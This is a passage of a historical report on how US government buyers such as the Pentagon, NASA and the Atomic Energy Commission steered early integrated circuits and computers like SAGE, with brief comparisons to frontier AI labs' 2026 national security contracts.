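# How early government customers steered computing, and what that implies for frontier AI labs

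## What an anchor customer is and how a buyer steers a technology

An anchor customer is a buyer whose early, large or assured orders make it worthwhile to develop or produce a technology before other buyers exist. For much of computing, that buyer was the United States government. Its armed services, nuclear weapons laboratories, space agency and codebreakers bought the first integrated circuits (complete electronic circuits on one piece of semiconductor) and many of the first electronic computers. The Defense Department also paid for the experimental network that grew into the internet. *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of federal support for computing, says that government dominated the field before 1960 both "as a funder and as a customer".

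Historians and economists disagree about whether the government, as an early customer, only sped up the development of computers that firms would have built anyway or steered them towards military purposes. The disagreement is relevant because frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now hold national security contracts too.

### What makes a customer an anchor

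Property developers use the word "anchor" for the large shop whose lease makes a shopping centre worth building. American law applies the term to commercial space ventures. The section of NASA's purchasing rules titled *Anchor tenancy contracts* defines an anchor tenancy as an arrangement in which the government agrees to buy enough of a commercial space product or service to make the venture viable. NASA may sign such a contract for multiple years, up to a maximum of ten, only if actual or potential customers outside government have been identified, private capital is at risk, and the venture can survive in the long run without government purchases. A finding of Congress, reproduced on GovInfo, also favours anchor tenancy for projects with a reasonable chance of developing non-federal markets.

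The government buyers of the 1950s were motivated mainly by national security, and any civilian market that followed was a by-product. This report therefore uses "anchor customer" more broadly than NASA's rules do, to include buyers who never asked whether anyone else would want the technology.

An anchor customer also doesn't have to be the main buyer. Mowery (2011), in *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software*, gives the example of the IBM 650, the best-selling computer of the 1950s. IBM forecast 250 sales, including 50 to the federal government. Those expected government sales influenced IBM's decision to begin full-scale development, and the company went on to sell 1,800.

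### Buyer, funder and rule-maker

The state can influence a technology as a buyer, a funder or a rule-maker. A buyer pays for a product or service, which is called procurement. A funder pays for research and development, often through a contract, whether or not it buys the result. A rule-maker tells firms what they may or must do, through patent law, antitrust suits, export controls and secrecy orders.

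Semiconductors in the 1950s show why it is useful to keep these apart. In 1959 most federal R&D contracts in the industry went to established electronics companies. Newer firms such as Texas Instruments and Fairchild received only 22 percent of them, yet made 63 percent of the industry's sales. The government often bought from these newer firms, and Mowery judges that its purchases did at least as much as its research money to shape the industry. Rule-making mattered too. In 1956 the telephone company AT&T, whose Bell Laboratories had invented the transistor, settled a federal antitrust suit and began to license its semiconductor patents to anyone at nominal rates. This spread the technology widely without the government having to buy anything.

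One agency often plays several of these roles. The National Bureau of Standards, the federal agency for weights and measures, chose suppliers for other agencies and ordered the first three Univacs, the first commercial stored-program computers, for the Census Bureau and the Air Force. When the Univacs ran late, the Bureau built a computer itself. *An Existential Entrepreneur*, a study of the US military and microcircuits between 1940 and 1965, describes the armed services as a "price-insensitive customer" for products whose development they had funded. In cases like that, it is hard to separate the effect of the purchases from the effect of the research funding.

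The same few agencies appear repeatedly in this history. The National Research Council traces the origins of several of them to a crisis, either the end of the Second World War or the Soviet launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957.

| Agency | Its task | One thing it did for computing |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense (the Pentagon) | Runs the Army, Navy and Air Force | Bought semiconductors, computers and custom software |
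| Army Signal Corps | Army communications | Bought early transistors for radios |
| Office of Naval Research | Military research since 1946 | Supported Whirlwind, MIT's first digital computer |
| National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) | Measurement, standards, technical advice | Ordered and built early computers for other agencies |
| Atomic Energy Commission | Nuclear weapons and nuclear power | Bought the fastest computers for its laboratories |
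| Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) | Advanced defence research, after Sputnik | Funded the ARPANET, forerunner of the internet |
| NASA | Civilian space flight, after Sputnik | Chose integrated circuits for the Apollo guidance computer |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Codebreaking and the protection of codes | Funded IBM's work on computer memory |
| National Science Foundation | Civilian research funding since 1950 | Paid for university research and networks |

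### How a buyer steers

A buyer's simplest tool is the specification, the written statement of what a product must do. The military wanted components that worked over a wider range of temperatures than was possible with germanium, the usual material in early transistors. In *Anteing Up*, a RAND paper on the microelectronics industry, Slomovic (1988) calls this requirement a major source of demand for silicon, at a time when silicon was hard to purify and germanium still performed better at high frequencies. Silicon later turned out to suit integrated circuits as well, so it is hard to say whether the military changed the industry's direction or just chose silicon before the industry would have done so itself.

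A more direct way to steer a technology is to pay more for it. In the middle and late 1950s the military paid, on average, about twice the private price for a semiconductor device. Sometimes a customer's promise to take the product is enough, without a higher price. IBM built its 701 computer, which it also called the Defense Calculator, partly on the assurance that the weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore would each take at least one.

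A state customer can also decide who learns about a technology, by restricting knowledge of it or by spreading it. Bell Laboratories was so worried that the military would classify the transistor that it gave notice of the device only a week before the public announcement. Slomovic points out that Bell could wait that long only because it had done the work without government money. The armed services did not demand classification, and they later paid to distribute 3,000 copies of the proceedings of a Bell symposium on transistors.

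The worry returned in 2026, when Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the administration asked the labs to pause that work. It is unclear whether all of them did.

A mandate, a rule that agencies may buy only products that meet a named standard, reaches further than a specification for a single order. The Pentagon sponsored the effort that produced COBOL, a programming language for business. It then required every general-purpose computer it bought to support COBOL and every business program for defence use to be written in it. Mowery argues that this requirement helped COBOL spread because the Pentagon bought so much custom software.

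Customers steer suppliers partly through people. Cuthbert Hurd, who ran IBM's Applied Science Department, joined the company in 1949 directly from the Atomic Energy Commission's laboratory at Oak Ridge. A supplier that hires from its customer, or whose engineers spend their days on the customer's problems, may come to see those problems as the interesting ones even if no contract requires it.

Finally, a customer can threaten to shut a supplier out. Anthropic and the Pentagon failed to agree on terms for the company's Claude models. Anthropic wanted assurances that the models would not be used in fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk.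 This designation is a formal finding that a supplier's products endanger national security, and it bars those products from specified government systems and contracts.

The designation rested on two legal bases, and the courts have split over them. In August 2026 a federal judge in California found one unlawful and called it retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). The restrictions also cover defence contractors that use Claude for Pentagon work, so exclusion can cost a supplier more than its direct sales to the government.

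### What would have happened without this customer?

A customer can put pressure on a technology's developers without changing what they build. To say that a customer steered a technology is to claim that it would have developed differently otherwise. The main question in this history is therefore what would have been built, and when, without this customer.

A customer can affect when a product arrives, what it is like, or both. It might bring a product forward by five years without changing its design, or change its material, price or features but not its arrival date. Bringing a product forward might also change what later products are like, if they follow conventions set by the early ones.

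The economist Vernon Ruttan (2006) argued in *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?*, a lecture on his book of the same name, that commercial computers, semiconductors and the internet would all have arrived substantially later without military research and especially military procurement. *Review article*, an assessment of the book, found its research too casual to support its conclusions.

Slomovic sets out the opposite possibility, that the industry would have arisen without government. On this view, the major advances in semiconductors came from work the government did not fund, the telephone system was a big enough customer to justify inventing the transistor, and computers would eventually have grown complicated enough to need integrated circuits. The government at best produced the industry "a few years earlier". But she concludes that whether the industry would have arisen without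 government is a meaningless question, because the process is so tangled, with new capabilities and new uses each leading to the other.

Any single answer about what an entire industry would have done over thirty years without government customers deserves distrust. The question still makes sense for one product and one decision, such as whether IBM would have built the 701 without two weapons laboratories waiting for it, and company records may contain relevant evidence.

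Comparisons with other industries can also help, but only to a degree. Telecommunications was a neighbouring technology that developed in the same country and decades as computing, but AT&T did most of the research for civilian purposes and Cold War demand had little influence. AT&T was also a regulated monopoly that could charge telephone users for the research at Bell Laboratories, so it differed from the computer makers in much more than its customers. The National Research Council uses this example to warn that the lesson depends on the case chosen. It cites the economist Richard Nelson, who studied seven American industries and found it very hard to draw clear lessons for future policy from any of them. Lessons are also hard to draw because decades can pass between a research programme and the products that use its results, and many other causes act in that time.

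### A small model of steering by revenue

The simplest theory of steering is that firms follow the money. The model below is an illustration of that theory and estimates nothing.

Suppose a firm must choose one emphasis, x, for its products, from 0 (made entirely for civilian needs) to 1 (made entirely for the state's). Let s be the state share, meaning here the fraction of the firm's revenue that comes from government. Each kind of customer grows unhappier with the square of the distance between the product and what it wants, and the firm weights each by its share of revenue. The firm then picks x to minimise

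s(1 − x)² + (1 − s)x²

Multiplying this out gives (x − s)² + s(1 − s). The second term does not depend on x, so the firm does best by choosing x = s, which makes the first term zero. A firm that gets a third of its revenue from the state therefore moves a third of the way towards the state's needs.

Slomovic reproduces figures showing that the government bought 85 percent of American integrated circuit shipments in 1964 and 37 percent in 1968. If a typical firm's revenue was split the same way, its best emphasis fell from 0.85 to 0.37 in four years. On this theory, an anchor customer has a strong influence on a technology at first, but that influence fades quickly.

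The theory leaves out the cost of changing course. A firm still at 0.85 in 1968 would have scored 0.46 on the formula, when it could have scored 0.23 by moving. It would have moved only if closing that gap was worth more than the cost of new tools, designs and staff. Otherwise, it would have kept following its first customer's preferences even after that customer's orders ended. Researchers on organisations have a related idea called imprinting, which is the lasting effect of a firm's founding conditions on how it works.

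The model also leaves out pressure that does not come through revenue. When s is zero, it predicts that the state has no influence, but Bell Laboratories was arranging its announcement of the transistor around the military before anyone had sold one. The prospect of orders can also influence a company before it makes any sales. Mowery compares that prospect to a prize, which led Texas Instruments to spend its own money on the integrated circuit.

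The model also does not cover timing. In it, the firm always exists and can always afford to build something, but an anchor customer matters because without one there may be no product yet.

Four competing views of the history could fill these gaps. One is that state orders sped up what firms already wanted to make, and its best example is the integrated circuit. Some historians argue instead that military needs pushed computing towards designs that civilian buyers would not have asked for, as in air defence and automatic machine tools. Others find that firms followed their own plans and sold the state the results, as with Fairchild's transistors and some database software. The fourth view is that the terms of purchase matter most. The same spending can open a technology up or close it off, depending on what the buyer requires about secrecy, standards and rival suppliers, and the main example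 is the early internet. Different views could be right about different products, or about the same product at different times.

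## The view that state orders sped up what firms already wanted: integrated circuits

In 1962 the federal government bought every integrated circuit that American firms sold. By 1968 its share had fallen to 37 percent by value, in a market 78 times as large. This change is the best evidence for the view that state orders mainly sped computing up.

On this view, a new component usually costs too much for anyone who has an alternative, so its makers sell few and don't get the practice they need to bring the cost down. Military and space agencies solved this problem for integrated circuits by paying high prices early, for missiles and spacecraft that had no room for anything bulkier. As output rose, costs fell and civilian buyers came in. The economist John Tilton collected the sales figures in 1971, and Richard Levin worked out the mechanism in a 1982 study. Mowery, who draws on both, holds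 that military demand cut prices far enough to create the large commercial market.

Slomovic cites Levin's list of the orders' effects, which includes more than price and volume. The government paid in instalments as work went on, which gave suppliers cash and lowered their risk, and military users told suppliers in detail how the parts performed. Still, Levin calls public policy's contribution to microelectronics modest compared with its contribution to farming or aviation.

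### Apollo bought a part already on sale

In August 1961 NASA hired MIT's Instrumentation Laboratory to design the guidance system for its Moon flights, including a computer. Eldon Hall, who led the computer's design, had been pursuing integrated circuits for two years. In 1959 he met Jack Kilby, the Texas Instruments engineer who had built a working one in 1958. The Navy paid $1,000 each for 64 of Kilby's circuits so that Hall could try them for the Polaris missile. Texas Instruments made them by hand and delivered them in 1962, too late for Polaris, according to *Silicon Chips Take Man to the Moon* (Laws, 2019).

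Fairchild Semiconductor was quicker. Kilby had joined the parts of his circuit with fine gold wires, but Fairchild's engineers laid metal lines on the chip's surface, which suited mass production. They put their first circuit on the market in March 1961, two months before President Kennedy asked Congress for a Moon landing. On 27 February 1962 Hall's laboratory ordered 100 Fairchild circuits at $43.50 each, and Fairchild shipped them within days. The laboratory bought 200 more in April at $29.10, then another 1,000 five weeks later, according to EEJournal's *The First ICs on the Moon*. One of Hall's engineers showed that the new parts would make the computer smaller, lighter and two and a half times as fast. NASA approved the change that December.

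The computer had to be light, small and extremely reliable, and it had to use little power. Hall (1965), in *A Case History of the AGC Integrated Logic Circuits*, explains that he met these goals by building all the logic from one type of part, the three-input NOR gate. This circuit gives an output only when all three inputs are off, and enough of them wired together can carry out any logical operation. Because the laboratory used only one type of part, it bought that part in bulk, which let it test enough gates to trust them.

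Hall's other reason for choosing this gate matters more to the argument about steering. The gate was the only one he could get in large quantities when he decided to use integrated circuits, and it was simple enough for several firms to make interchangeable copies. NASA's laboratory set demanding goals and met them with a part from Fairchild's catalogue. However, Hall had the Norden company make a custom amplifier to read the computer's memory.

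The first version of the computer, Block I, took nearly 200,000 gates at an average of $20 to $30 each, for a total of $4 million to $6 million. The second version, Block II, which flew to the Moon, took about 800,000 circuits, each with two gates. Philco-Ford made most of these circuits after quoting a lower price than its rivals. Each Block II computer weighed 58 pounds and filled one cubic foot.

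Sources disagree about how much of the industry's output Apollo bought. Laws puts it at 60 percent of American production in 1963, while EEJournal gives 40 percent "at one point". Sales figures fit the lower number better. Even if NASA's contractors had bought every Block I gate in 1963 and paid $30 for each, they would have spent $6 million, or 38 percent of the industry's $16 million in sales that year.

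### Minuteman II ordered circuits of its own

The idea of using integrated circuits in Minuteman, the Air Force's long-range nuclear missile, came to the Air Force from a contractor. In 1962 the Air Force wanted a version that flew further without carrying less or failing more often. According to Air Force Systems Command's *Integrated Circuits Come of Age* (2018), an official history that dates from about 1965 despite its catalogue date, a better engine would have required a whole programme of development and testing, and the only other way to gain range was to shrink the guidance electronics. Autonetics, the North American Aviation division working on the improved missile, compared three methods of shrinking them and proposed integrated circuits.

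In 1962, Autonetics gave Texas Instruments a contract to design circuits specially for the Minuteman missile, and Westinghouse and Clevite developed others. The number of circuits in the Texas Instruments contract is uncertain. The Computer History Museum's *1962*, an entry on the first computers to use integrated circuits, gives 22, but the museum's description of a set of the chips in its collection gives 13. Neither entry explains the difference. Both say that the circuits were custom designs and that by 1965 Minuteman had overtaken Apollo as the largest single user of integrated circuits.

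The number and price of the missile's circuits are harder to establish. The best clue is from April 1965, when BusinessWeek's *A tiny chip brings a big payoff* reported that a division of North American Aviation had ordered $16 million worth of circuits. If that division was Autonetics, as seems likely, one missile contractor's order equalled a fifth of the industry's sales for the year. At the 1965 average price of around $10, $16 million would have bought 1.6 million circuits, but the actual number was probably lower because custom designs tend to cost more.

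Of the two programmes, Minuteman is harder to reconcile with the view that the state only sped things up, because no civilian firm wanted circuits designed around a missile's guidance computer. Slomovic notes that suppliers sometimes sold a military device directly to civilians, but more often used what they had learned on military production to make different circuits for the commercial market.

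### What the state bought and what it paid

The sales figures below are Tilton's. History of Computer Communications' *The Integrated Circuit* also reproduces them. The state share is the fraction of American integrated circuit sales, by value, that went to the federal government.

| Year | Total sales ($ million) | Sales to government ($ million) | State share | Approximate average price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
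| 1962 | 4 | 4 | 100% | – |
| 1963 | 16 | 15 | 94% | $20 |
| 1964 | 41 | 35 | 85% | $20 |
| 1965 | 79 | 57 | 72% | $10 |
| 1966 | 148 | 78 | 53% | $5.50 |
| 1967 | 228 | 98 | 43% | – |
| 1968 | 312 | 115 | 37% | – |

The price estimates are rougher than the sales figures. The 1963 price comes from Electronics World's *Integrated Circuit Industry* (1965), which also projected a price of $1 by 1970. The prices for 1964 through 1966 are total sales divided by the number of circuits. Air Force Systems Command counted about two million circuits for 1964 and expected eight million in 1965 and 27 million in 1966. It is hard to believe that the price didn't change from 1963 to 1964, so at least one of those two estimates is probably wrong.

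Tilton's figures for government purchases in the first three years are estimates, and the later shares are also open to dispute. Mowery prints a second series, from other authors, that puts the government's share of 1965 sales at 55 percent instead of 72.

Government purchases rose every year. The government's share of sales fell only because civilian sales grew faster, from about $6 million in 1964 to $197 million in 1968.

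### How much of the price fall came from state orders?

A learning curve is the regular fall in unit cost each time total past output doubles. If a circuit costs C₀ when firms have made Q₀ of them in all, then by the time they have made Q the cost is

C = C₀ × (1 − r)ⁿ, where n = log₂(Q / Q₀)

Here n is the number of doublings and r is the fall in cost at each one. Mowery reports Tilton's estimate that early semiconductor costs fell 20 to 30 percent with each doubling. After three doublings, a device that cost $100 would cost $51 at the slower rate and $34 at the faster one.

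The formula fits the price data fairly well. At the prices above, firms made perhaps 900,000 circuits before 1964, which brings the total to 2.9 million by the end of 1964 and about 38 million by the end of 1966. That is a thirteenfold rise, or 3.7 doublings. Starting from $20, the formula gives a 1966 price of about $8.70 at the slower rate and $5.30 at the faster one. The actual price was about $5.50, so learning at the top of Tilton's range could explain all of the fall.

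We can see what state orders contributed by imagining the market without them. This assumes that civilians would still have bought the same number of circuits on the same dates, and that the state's share of circuits equaled its share of spending.

| | End of 1964 | End of 1966 |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits made so far | 2.9 million | 38 million |
| Circuits made for civilian buyers | 0.35 million | 15 million |
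| Doublings that state orders added | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| Actual price | $20 | $5.50 |
| Price without state orders, at 20% per doubling | $40 | $7.40 |
| Price without state orders, at 30% per doubling | $59 | $8.80 |

On these assumptions, circuits in 1964 would have cost two to three times as much without the state. By 1966 they would have cost about 33 to 60 percent more.

The two assumptions bias the estimate in opposite directions. Civilians would not have bought as many circuits at $40 or $59 as they did at $20, so the industry would have learned more slowly than the table implies. But the state probably paid more per circuit than civilians did, so its share of the circuits sold was smaller than its share of sales revenue. If it paid twice as much, as it did for semiconductors in the late 1950s, its orders added a little over two doublings by the end of 1964 instead of three, and the price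 without them would have been between $33 and $45.

Either way, the early orders had far more effect per dollar. Government purchases up to the end of 1964 came to $54 million and added two or three doublings. By the end of 1966, one more doubling would have required another 38 million circuits, costing about $200 million at that year's price. A customer who wants to move an industry down its learning curve gets the best value by buying before anyone else does.

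New manufacturing techniques lowered prices too, not just practice. In 1963 Fairchild struggled to fill its Apollo orders because so few of the chips on each slice of silicon worked. Ed Porter, a technician, suggested first growing a special layer of silicon on the slice, a method called epitaxy that engineers had recently developed for transistors. The number of working chips rose more than 25-fold. Apollo's orders made the problem urgent, but the remedy came from transistor work and would have been available to a civilian producer too. A smooth learning curve averages over jumps like this one, some of which owe little to the number of circuits already made.

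Firms can also cut prices before their costs fall. In May 1964 Fairchild made a price cut that startled the industry. Electronics (1964), a trade magazine, quoted spokesmen for Texas Instruments and Hughes Aircraft who said Fairchild was dumping circuits that couldn't meet government specifications. As competitors, they had a motive to say so. But if they were right, strict military standards had left Fairchild with rejects that were good enough for civilian use, and state orders lowered civilian prices by a route other than learning.

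The earliest price quotations are an even poorer guide to cost. RadioLocman's *No Electronics, No Moon Landing* describes a chart showing the price of Fairchild's circuits falling from $120 to $10 between December 1961 and October 1962. Yet the Block I gates, most of which Fairchild shipped later, averaged two or three times the $10 price.

### The firms found the method

The US Army, Navy and Air Force each funded research into something like the integrated circuit, but none of these programmes produced it, which suggests that the state did not set the direction of the technology. The Army spent $26 million between 1957 and 1963, mostly at RCA, on stacking tiny separate components into modules. The Navy worked on thin-film circuits. The Air Force backed "molecular electronics", which aimed to make a single block of material do the work of a whole circuit without containing recognisable transistors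 or resistors.

Kilby's circuit fitted none of these programmes. He made ordinary components out of one piece of semiconductor and had the circuit working on 28 August 1958 without government funding, though he knew of the military's interest. The Air Force later gave Texas Instruments a $1.15 million contract to develop the idea.

In its history, Air Force Systems Command instead calls the integrated circuit the first practical result of molecular electronics. But by its own dates, the first molecular electronics contract, with Westinghouse, began in April 1959, eight months after Kilby's demonstration. The Command also acknowledges there that Fairchild developed its circuits without government support.

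Slomovic quotes a 1977 MIT study which found that substantially none of the major innovations in semiconductors came directly from defence-sponsored projects. *Defense Procurement Funding to Business Enterprises in the Development of U.S. Electronics* (Ran, 2007) cites a judgement by Mowery and the economist Richard Nelson that state-funded miniaturisation programmes at RCA and Westinghouse may have contributed to both companies falling behind once integrated circuits arrived.

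The armed services funded three methods, none of which won, yet the state still got its integrated circuit. Mowery's comparison of military orders to a prize offers an explanation. A research contract pays for a method whether or not it works, while a prize pays for a result and lets anyone try any method at their own expense. The services had never limited their purchases to the methods they had funded, so anyone with a small, reliable circuit could sell it to them.

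The comparison also shows that a buyer who offers a prize still has influence, because the buyer decides what wins. According to Slomovic, Texas Instruments apparently had only the military in mind when Kilby did his work. Mowery thinks the company wanted to expand its military market first and its commercial market eventually, and he cites as evidence a small computer it built early on to demonstrate the circuits. This was probably the 1961 machine that used 587 integrated circuits in place of 8,500 separate components. If so, it is weak evidence of commercial plans, because Texas Instruments built it for the Air Force, according to the Computer History Museum.

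### Whose priorities were size, weight and reliability?

The main objection to this view is that a company running its payroll on a computer in the basement had little reason to pay extra for lighter electronics, while a missile designer would pay almost anything to save a pound. The first integrated circuits were fairly slow and cost many times as much as the separate components they replaced. In 1960 the trade magazine *EDN* doubted that small electronics mattered much even in missiles and spacecraft. It said the main problem there was the size and weight of batteries and solar cells.

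The most telling evidence is IBM's decision not to use integrated circuits in the System/360, its new line of computers. In 1960 IBM was the largest private customer of every major semiconductor firm. If the biggest civilian buyer didn't want integrated circuits, it is odd to say the state sped up what the market was about to ask for. It would be more accurate to say the state gave firms a reason to make smaller components when their other customers wanted cheaper ones.

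Defenders of the view reply that civilians soon wanted the same circuits for their own reasons. The first commercial product to contain one was a quarter-ounce Zenith hearing aid, which used a modified version of a circuit designed for a NASA satellite. Scientific Data Systems, a start-up, shipped a computer with integrated circuits in 1964. Burroughs planned to buy 20 million circuits from Fairchild for a single line of business computers, about twenty times as many as Apollo used. Fairchild and the other leading makers then had little capacity to spare for NASA's exacting orders, so Philco-Ford made most of the circuits that went to the Moon.

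These buyers had reasons besides size to want integrated circuits. By about 1965 an integrated circuit cost less than the same circuit built from separate parts. Slomovic explains that most of the cost of a chip lies in processing the silicon and then assembling and packaging it, so extra components on the same chip add little. Making components smaller, which the missile designers wanted in order to save weight, therefore also made each one cheaper. Many failures occurred at the connections between components, so a circuit with fewer connections was also more reliable, in a bank as well as in a missile.

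That overlap makes the integrated circuit a case of state orders speeding up what firms already wanted. It came from the way chips are made, so nobody in the Air Force had to plan it. The overlap was limited, though, because the military wanted circuits that could withstand radiation and extreme temperatures, and most civilian buyers had no use for either.

Nobody knows how much time the state saved. EEJournal suggests that without Apollo the integrated circuit might have taken up to a decade longer to become the mainstay of electronics, but offers no calculation. IBM, the largest civilian buyer, didn't ship a computer with integrated circuits until 1969, after years of state orders had helped to bring the price down, which suggests that it would have waited longer without those orders. Zenith and Scientific Data Systems might have used integrated circuits anyway, but in 1964 they would have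 been almost the only customers, and each circuit would have cost perhaps $40 instead of $20.

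## The view that military needs bent computing: air defence and machine tools

Historians who think military needs changed the direction of computing rely heavily on air defence and the machining of aircraft parts, and on the university laboratories that trained many of the people involved. Around 1950, hardly any civilian customer wanted a computer that could track a fleet of bombers or a milling machine controlled by punched tape. Air defence and machining are therefore better tests of whether military buyers changed what the industry made than the integrated circuit, which missile designers and hearing-aid makers ended up wanting in much the same form.

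### What the critics mean by distortion

Paul Forman, a historian of physics, made the best-known charge in a 1987 article on American physics after the Second World War. According to Forman's figures, which Kaiser (2020) reviews in an MIT lecture, American funding for basic research in physics grew 25-fold over about fifteen years from just before the war, or roughly 24 percent a year. Defence-related agencies, including the Atomic Energy Commission, supplied 96 percent of that funding in 1949. Congress created the civilian National Science Foundation in 1950, but by 1954 the defence share had risen to 98 percent.

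Forman argued that physicists still felt free while their interests shifted towards techniques and devices with military uses, such as the maser (a microwave amplifier that led to the laser), and away from basic questions about nature. He did not claim that generals were choosing the experiments. Physicists at the time could see at least part of the shift. In *Physics, physicists, and security*, Phelps and Pollard (1956) wrote that for fifteen years a high proportion of American physicists' working hours had related to national security "in one way or another".

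Stuart Leslie (1993), in *The Cold War and American Science*, argues more broadly that military contracts determined which science and engineering problems MIT and Stanford considered important, what their students learned and where those students later worked. He grants that science gained money, prestige and political influence, but thinks it gave up its independence and integrity in return.

Paul Edwards, a historian of computing, is as interested in ideas as in money. *Eindämmung*, a German summary of his book *The Closed World* (1996), starts from containment, the American policy of holding communism back. The policy came with an image of a closed space, surrounded and sealed by American military power. That image made computers seem worth building, because with them it seemed possible to watch and control such a space from a single room.

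David Noble, a historian of technology, argued that the Air Force and factory managers had backed one kind of automation over others because it took control away from skilled machinists.

These complaints need different kinds of evidence. Noble says a promising design lost for bad reasons, and surviving records of the rival designs can help check that. Forman and Leslie write mostly about questions people didn't ask and careers they didn't have, which leave fewer records.

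### How a flight simulator became an air defence computer

In 1944 the Navy approved a study at MIT for a flight simulator that could imitate many kinds of aircraft. Jay Forrester, a graduate student in electrical engineering, led the project. According to *Military Roots*, a chapter of Kenneth Flamm's history *Creating the Computer* (1988), Forrester's group first planned to use an analog computer, which represents numbers by physical quantities such as voltages. They couldn't make one fast and flexible enough. At a conference in October 1945 they learned about the digital computers being built at the University of Pennsylvania and soon switched to a digital design.

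Their new machine, Whirlwind, differed from most early computers because the simulator required it to work in real time, keeping up with events outside it. A scientist could wait overnight for the answer to an equation, but a pilot who moved the controls needed the simulated aircraft to respond at once.

Whirlwind was also by far the most expensive of the early American computer projects. When the Office of Naval Research took over the Navy's side, MIT's request for the 1949 financial year was nearly $1.5 million, about 80 percent of the office's mathematics budget. Forrester's group defended the project by describing other military uses for such computers, including air traffic control, missile guidance and gunfire control. They estimated that this programme would cost $2 billion over fifteen years. The Navy wasn't persuaded. It cut Whirlwind's funding to $750,000 for the following year,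 and in 1950 a review panel concluded that the computer had no suitable mission.

The Air Force needed a way to defend the United States against long-range bombers. The Soviet Union had tested a nuclear weapon in 1949, the Korean War had begun in 1950, and existing US air defences were inadequate. The Air Force provided about $600,000 of the roughly $900,000 that Whirlwind spent in the 1951 financial year. MIT then set up Lincoln Laboratory to design the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, or SAGE, a network of computers that would collect radar reports and guide fighters towards enemy bombers.

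Whirlwind is a rare case where it is fairly clear what would have happened without a particular customer. The Navy was withdrawing, its panel saw no use for the machine, and no civilian buyer was waiting. Without the Air Force, the project would probably have continued on a small scale or stopped.

It is less clear that the Air Force bent computing to its needs. Forrester's group was promoting computers for military command before the Air Force became its main funder. In a talk announcement on the Computer History Museum's *Paul Edwards* page, Edwards himself holds that SAGE began with academic scientists and engineers, "not with military imperatives", although he adds that military funding and world events spurred it on. *The Air Force Goes Digital* (Rozee 2015) describes how MIT's scientists struggled to sell the generals an expensive and unreliable digital computer. Large parts of the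 Air Force preferred ADIS, a University of Michigan system that updated the existing radar defences with analog equipment and fitted the way the service already worked.

MIT's engineers and the Air Force influenced each other. The engineers persuaded the Air Force to adopt digital computing, and Air Force funding then kept them working on air defence for most of a decade.

Air defence shaped the design of the computers built for it, because they had to track bombers quickly. A bomber flying at 500 miles an hour covers more than eight miles a minute, so a correct position that arrives five minutes late is useless.

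| What air defence needed | What the SAGE designers did |
|---|---|
| Answers while the aircraft were still approaching | Used fast electronic logic and a new kind of memory |
| Operation day and night | Put two computers at each site, so that one could take over from the other, and tested for weak vacuum tubes before they failed |
| People who could judge what the radar had found | Gave operators display screens and a light-sensitive gun for picking out an aircraft |
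| Radar stations and command centres far apart | Sent digital data over telephone lines |

The Air Force installed pairs of these computers at 24 sites. Each computer had about 55,000 vacuum tubes, and each site drew some three megawatts of power. By the time the network was complete in the early 1960s, the greater danger was long-range missiles, which SAGE could do nothing about. But most of the nearly two dozen command and control systems that the Air Force began in the late 1950s descended in some way from SAGE (Volmar 2019, *The Computer in the Garbage Can*).

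### What IBM gained

In 1952 MIT picked IBM to build the SAGE computers. The National Research Council's history reports that IBM built 56 of them, earned more than $500 million, and had 7,000 to 8,000 employees working on the project at its peak. IBM made nineteen computers of another model, the 701, and rented them out for $20,000 a month each. Renting out all nineteen year-round would have brought in about $4.6 million a year, so IBM would have needed more than a century to match its income from SAGE.

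IBM also gained early experience with core memory, which Flamm considers perhaps Whirlwind's most important legacy. A core is a small magnetic ring that stores one binary digit in the direction of its magnetisation. The computer could read any core directly, whereas with the older mercury delay lines it had to wait for the right digit to come round. Core memory was also more reliable than the cathode ray tube memories that other designers were trying. MIT and IBM made it together for SAGE, and it was the usual choice for fast memory from the mid-1950s until the early 1970s.

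In 1949, while Forrester was working on core memory, An Wang at Harvard and Jan Rajchman at RCA were exploring similar ideas. Flamm judges Forrester's version technically superior, but with three groups working on the problem, civilian computers would probably have got core memory anyway. SAGE affected whose version they got, and it gave IBM experience in making core memory before most of its competitors.

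Thousands of IBM staff learned to design, build and maintain large computers that had to keep running, and some took that knowledge to commercial projects. It is unclear how much of it reached IBM's commercial work, partly because IBM eventually ran its military work through a separate federal division.

IBM's best-selling machines are evidence against the view that air defence bent the whole company. The 650 and the later 1401, of which IBM shipped more than 12,000, came from its laboratory in Endicott, New York, which specialised in small, cheap computers. The typical customer used them for accounts and payrolls, which did not require results within seconds. Both machines still used technology from military projects. The 650 stored its data on a magnetic drum, using ideas that IBM had licensed from Engineering Research Associates, a builder of codebreaking machines for the Navy, and the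 1401 used core memory.

### From bombers to airline seats

The best-known civilian descendant of SAGE is SABRE, the reservation system that IBM built for American Airlines. The two companies began talking after an IBM salesman happened to sit next to the airline's president on a flight in 1953. The airline had agents all over the country selling seats on the same aircraft. Each needed to know immediately what the others had sold, or the airline would sell one seat twice or leave it empty.

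SABRE was running across the airline's network by 1964. Telephone lines connected the agents' terminals to two IBM 7090 computers north of New York City, one of them a backup. IBM's early title for the project, Semi-Automatic Business Environment Research, copied the wording of SAGE, the air defence system. Air defence operators and ticket agents also had a similar problem, because many people in different places had to read and change one shared record before it went out of date. Programmers who had worked on air defence also helped bring the term "data base" into business use.

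American Airlines recognized its reservations problem independently of the Air Force. In 1952 it installed the Magnetronic Reservisor, a special-purpose machine that stored seat counts on a magnetic drum but couldn't store passengers' names. An airline already spending money on this problem would very likely have bought a computer for it eventually, even without SAGE. SAGE provided a supplier that had already built a large real-time system, had made expensive mistakes with public money, and had engineers who believed they could build another such system.

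SABRE therefore fits the view that the state sped up computing at least as well as the view that the state distorted it. There is little sign that airlines got a system less suited to them than they would otherwise have had, which one would have to show to call SABRE a distortion.

### Machine tools for jet aircraft

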